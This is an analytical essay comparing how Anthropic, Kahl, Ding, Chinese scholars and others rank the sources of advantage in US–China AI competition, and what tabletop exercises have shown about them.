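In May 2026 Anthropic divided the competition into four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, sales of AI systems abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It ranked model capability first because it expects this to have the largest geopolitical effects and to drive both adoption and foreign sales.

Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States stops chip smuggling, overseas chip rentals and large-scale distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has no models comparable to those of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheaper systems abroad.

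The second scenario weakens Anthropic's own ranking. In that scenario, Chinese models are about as far behind as they were in 2026, yet adoption shifts the balance of power. By this reasoning, models rank first only if the lead grows much longer than it is now.

Under the simple version of Gan's equation, a 12-month lead by 2028 would probably require policies that slow both China's own research and the flow of knowledge into the country. Even halving both would never produce a 24-month lead.

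Anthropic also assumes that a government can field a new military capability within weeks. The Pentagon has rarely been that quick, and a lead of several months is much less useful to a slow military, so Dotterrer ranks fielding speed first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this ranking because it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips and American models it wants to restrict. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China. A commercial interest doesn't make either company wrong, but the 12-to-24-month figure needs support from someone with less at stake.

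The limits on chip rentals and the new defences against distillation will partly test two of Anthropic's claims. If both measures remain in force through 2027 and China's lag stays at around seven months, Anthropic will have overestimated what such measures can do. If the lag reaches a year but buyers who are free to choose keep moving to Chinese AI, Anthropic will have been wrong that better models drive sales.

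### Several contests with different winners

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, doubts that there is a single AI race to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China compete separately over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technology that other countries use, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. He thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies would sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper technology abroad and lead in putting AI into machines.

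In 2025, Kahl and Mitre identified five contests in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including military adoption and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. They thought the United States had a narrow lead in models but a far more precarious position in the other four.

Kahl considers computing power the most important American advantage for now, with American companies controlling about 70% of the world's supply and Chinese companies about 10%. In January 2026, Kahl expected the approval of H200 chip sales to China to make a divided outcome more likely. Very few of those chips had reached China by July, which weakens that reason for expecting a divided outcome.

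Kahl's view is hard to refute because almost any mixed result fits it. The best evidence against it would be a lead in one contest that produced leads in the others. Anthropic expects this, because it thinks better models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. If the American lead in models were followed by American gains in robotics and manufacturing, where China is strong, the contests would look much less separate.

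### Adoption first

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity only after many industries learn to use them. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean this adoption within a country, rather than the spread of knowledge to rivals.

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) argues that adoption decided two earlier shifts in economic power. During the first industrial revolution, Britain taught practical mechanics to far more people than its rivals did, though they were better at training expert scientists and engineers. Britain's rise owed more to the use of iron machinery across many industries than to new ways of making textiles. In the late nineteenth century, the United States used machine tools in almost every industry, though it did not build the most sophisticated machines. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine power per manufacturing worker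 as Britain or Germany.

The American case is more convincing because Britain also invented much of the machinery it adopted, so its rise can't show whether invention or adoption mattered more. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding adds a third example. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had become the biggest user. Ding also points out that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, partly because it needed other inventions such as steam turbines.

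The theory is about economic growth. Ding told the Senate committee that it applies less to military power and control of supply chains, and those are the areas where a short lead in models or control over chipmaking machines would matter most.

In 2023 Ding thought China was much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. Ding sorted the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and adoption, then averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China averaged 13.8 for innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for adoption, against 26.9 for the United States. By 2026 Ding was less confident about the United States, and told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration had done more harm than good to the country's capacity for adoption.

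Other analysts think China is ahead in adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Kahl and Mitre report that China installs more industrial robots than any other country, but Ding listed robots among the technologies Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt.

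The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. The United States does better in cloud computing and business software, while China does better in factories. China can also install the most robots in total even if many of its companies have none. Ding's figures are also old, and some date from 2017 and 2018, before Beijing made AI adoption a national goal.

China's State Council has set ambitious targets of more than 70% AI adoption in six key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 (Caixin Global, 2026). Even if China meets them, the economic gains may be small, because a factory gains little from making more goods if it can't sell them at a profit. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point to weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices.

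If China met its targets and its productivity still grew no faster, that would count against Ding's ranking, though a few such years would not disprove a theory about change over decades. The ranking would fail sooner if a country turned a brief lead in models into lasting power before its rivals had time to adopt the technology.

### Partners first

Campbell and Doshi rank the combined scale of the United States and its partners first. Drexel (2026), of the Hudson Institute, reaches a related position in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* by doubting that either the United States or China will get far enough ahead in models to dominate. Drexel calls America's network of allies an untapped advantage in setting international AI rules, and thinks India is better placed than the United States to compete with China on affordable AI for poorer countries.

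Anthropic expects cause and effect to run in the opposite direction, with a commanding lead in models making the United States a more attractive partner and so enlarging the coalition and the market for American AI. Events in 2026 only partly support this. Allied governments wanted Anthropic's strongest models, but the June shutdown strengthened calls in India and elsewhere for alternatives.

Allied chipmaking supports the case for ranking partners first more directly. That case would weaken if partners refused to act together in a crisis because it cost too much, or if China built a working EUV machine. With such a machine, the coalition would be as large as before but would lose its strongest leverage over China's AI companies.

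### Rankings from China and from middle powers

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai ranks the whole industrial system above a temporary lead in models. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai argues that model capabilities spread easily, while chips, data, industrial strength and military uses of AI remain scarce. Cai doesn't assume that this favours China, and lists among its weaknesses a shortage of advanced chips, many unreliable applications and distrust among foreign customers.

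Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing ranks foreign users first. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di predicts that data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States will be decisive, because they will let one side improve its AI faster. Di wants China to win these markets with subsidies and diplomatic pressure, even at a loss. Di ranks compute lower, expecting China to go on the offensive in chips within about five years.

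Open-weight models spread easily because people can run them on their own machines, but the developer then gets neither data nor money from those users, which is a weakness in Di's plan. If Chinese models become the most widely used abroad and Chinese developers improve no faster as a result, Di's ranking will have been wrong.

Some of China's own developers doubt that they will win at the frontier. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke about this at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%, though this is only one person's estimate.

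In an article for a Greek foreign-policy council, Platias and Levite, a former Israeli security official, rank a country's ability to keep creating new advantages above a lead in any one technology. They warn the United States against mistaking a lead in AI for a strategy towards China. Their advice is sensible but hard to test, because it is usually clear only afterwards whether a country has kept creating advantages. Australia's Lowy Institute argues that whether AI is a race at all depends on whether it turns out to be a decisive weapon, as nuclear weapons were.

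### Disputes about facts and about winning

The most important factual dispute is whether AI will soon speed up its own development. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to produce better algorithms, which would produce a lasting lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final limits. They add that a rival would start catching up as soon as its own systems could improve themselves.

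Arbel and Tokson also think that a leader who speeds up can speed up its followers too, because each breakthrough shows them what works. They accept that some leads have lasted for decades, for much the same reasons that Gilli and Gilli give. Their strongest examples are EUV machines and stealth aircraft. They therefore advise the United States to invest in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation if it wants a lasting lead.

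Analysts with very different politics largely agree that chips are much harder to copy than models. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, shares this view with Arbel and Tokson, who want the United States to stop racing, and with Cai, who opposes American pressure on China. Di is the main exception, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay years behind Nvidia, which counts against Di's timetable.

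Sullivan and Feldman offer a way to choose a ranking for each of eight possible futures, defined by whether AI will reach superintelligence (far beyond human ability), whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. A model lead matters most if superintelligence is possible and copying is hard. Adoption and exports matter more if progress levels off and copying is easy. They generally value allies because partners add to American capacity, and allied help with export controls matters most when copying is hard. They want intelligence agencies to track the speed of copying and update the odds of each future, so the measured lag would help analysts decide which advantage to rank first.

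Analysts also mean different things by winning, so better data won't settle every dispute. Anthropic wants democracies to set the rules for AI by 2028. Ding means faster economic growth over decades, and Campbell and Doshi mean a favourable balance of power. A 12-month lead could matter a great deal for setting the rules by 2028 but hardly at all for growth over decades. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) measures success as the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that standard, a slower and more careful country could win.

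Even a country with a very large lead in AI would have to put it to use. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that one country builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that the country would gain power only by applying AGI to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, for example to raise economic growth or build new military capabilities, and that this could sometimes be unworkable.

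### What exercises have tested

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis. The exercise can show how the players make decisions, but it can't show how long a real lead would last, because the designers choose how fast the technology advances and spreads.

The largest body of experience on AI competition comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, rival teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and theft of model weights or algorithms was one of the most common events. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it. Companies usually sided with their home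 governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI.

These results fit the fast-copying claim, but they come from three facilitators' recollections rather than a controlled comparison. The rules of the game may also have contributed to the frequent ties. The blocs consisted of governments and their own companies, so the games provide little evidence about whether Japan or the Netherlands would support the United States.

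*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, in which participants advised the US president. The scenario began with China starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China.

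The exercise showed that beliefs about the value of a lead shape the advice a president would get, but it did not show whether those beliefs are right. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a race driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous, and that the United States should become more resilient instead.

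By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions of nine such scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, and Girven described their aim as preparedness rather than prediction. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises for allied officials. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per country managed a crisis in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. These exercises tested how cabinets respond to an emergency, but not whether they would give up exports to keep China behind.

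None of these exercises varied the length of the lead and allied help separately. A direct comparison would repeat the same crisis with an American lead of three months in some runs and 12 months in others, with allies helping in half the runs of each kind. Officials from allied countries would need to play their own governments, because American players may expect more cooperation than those governments would give.
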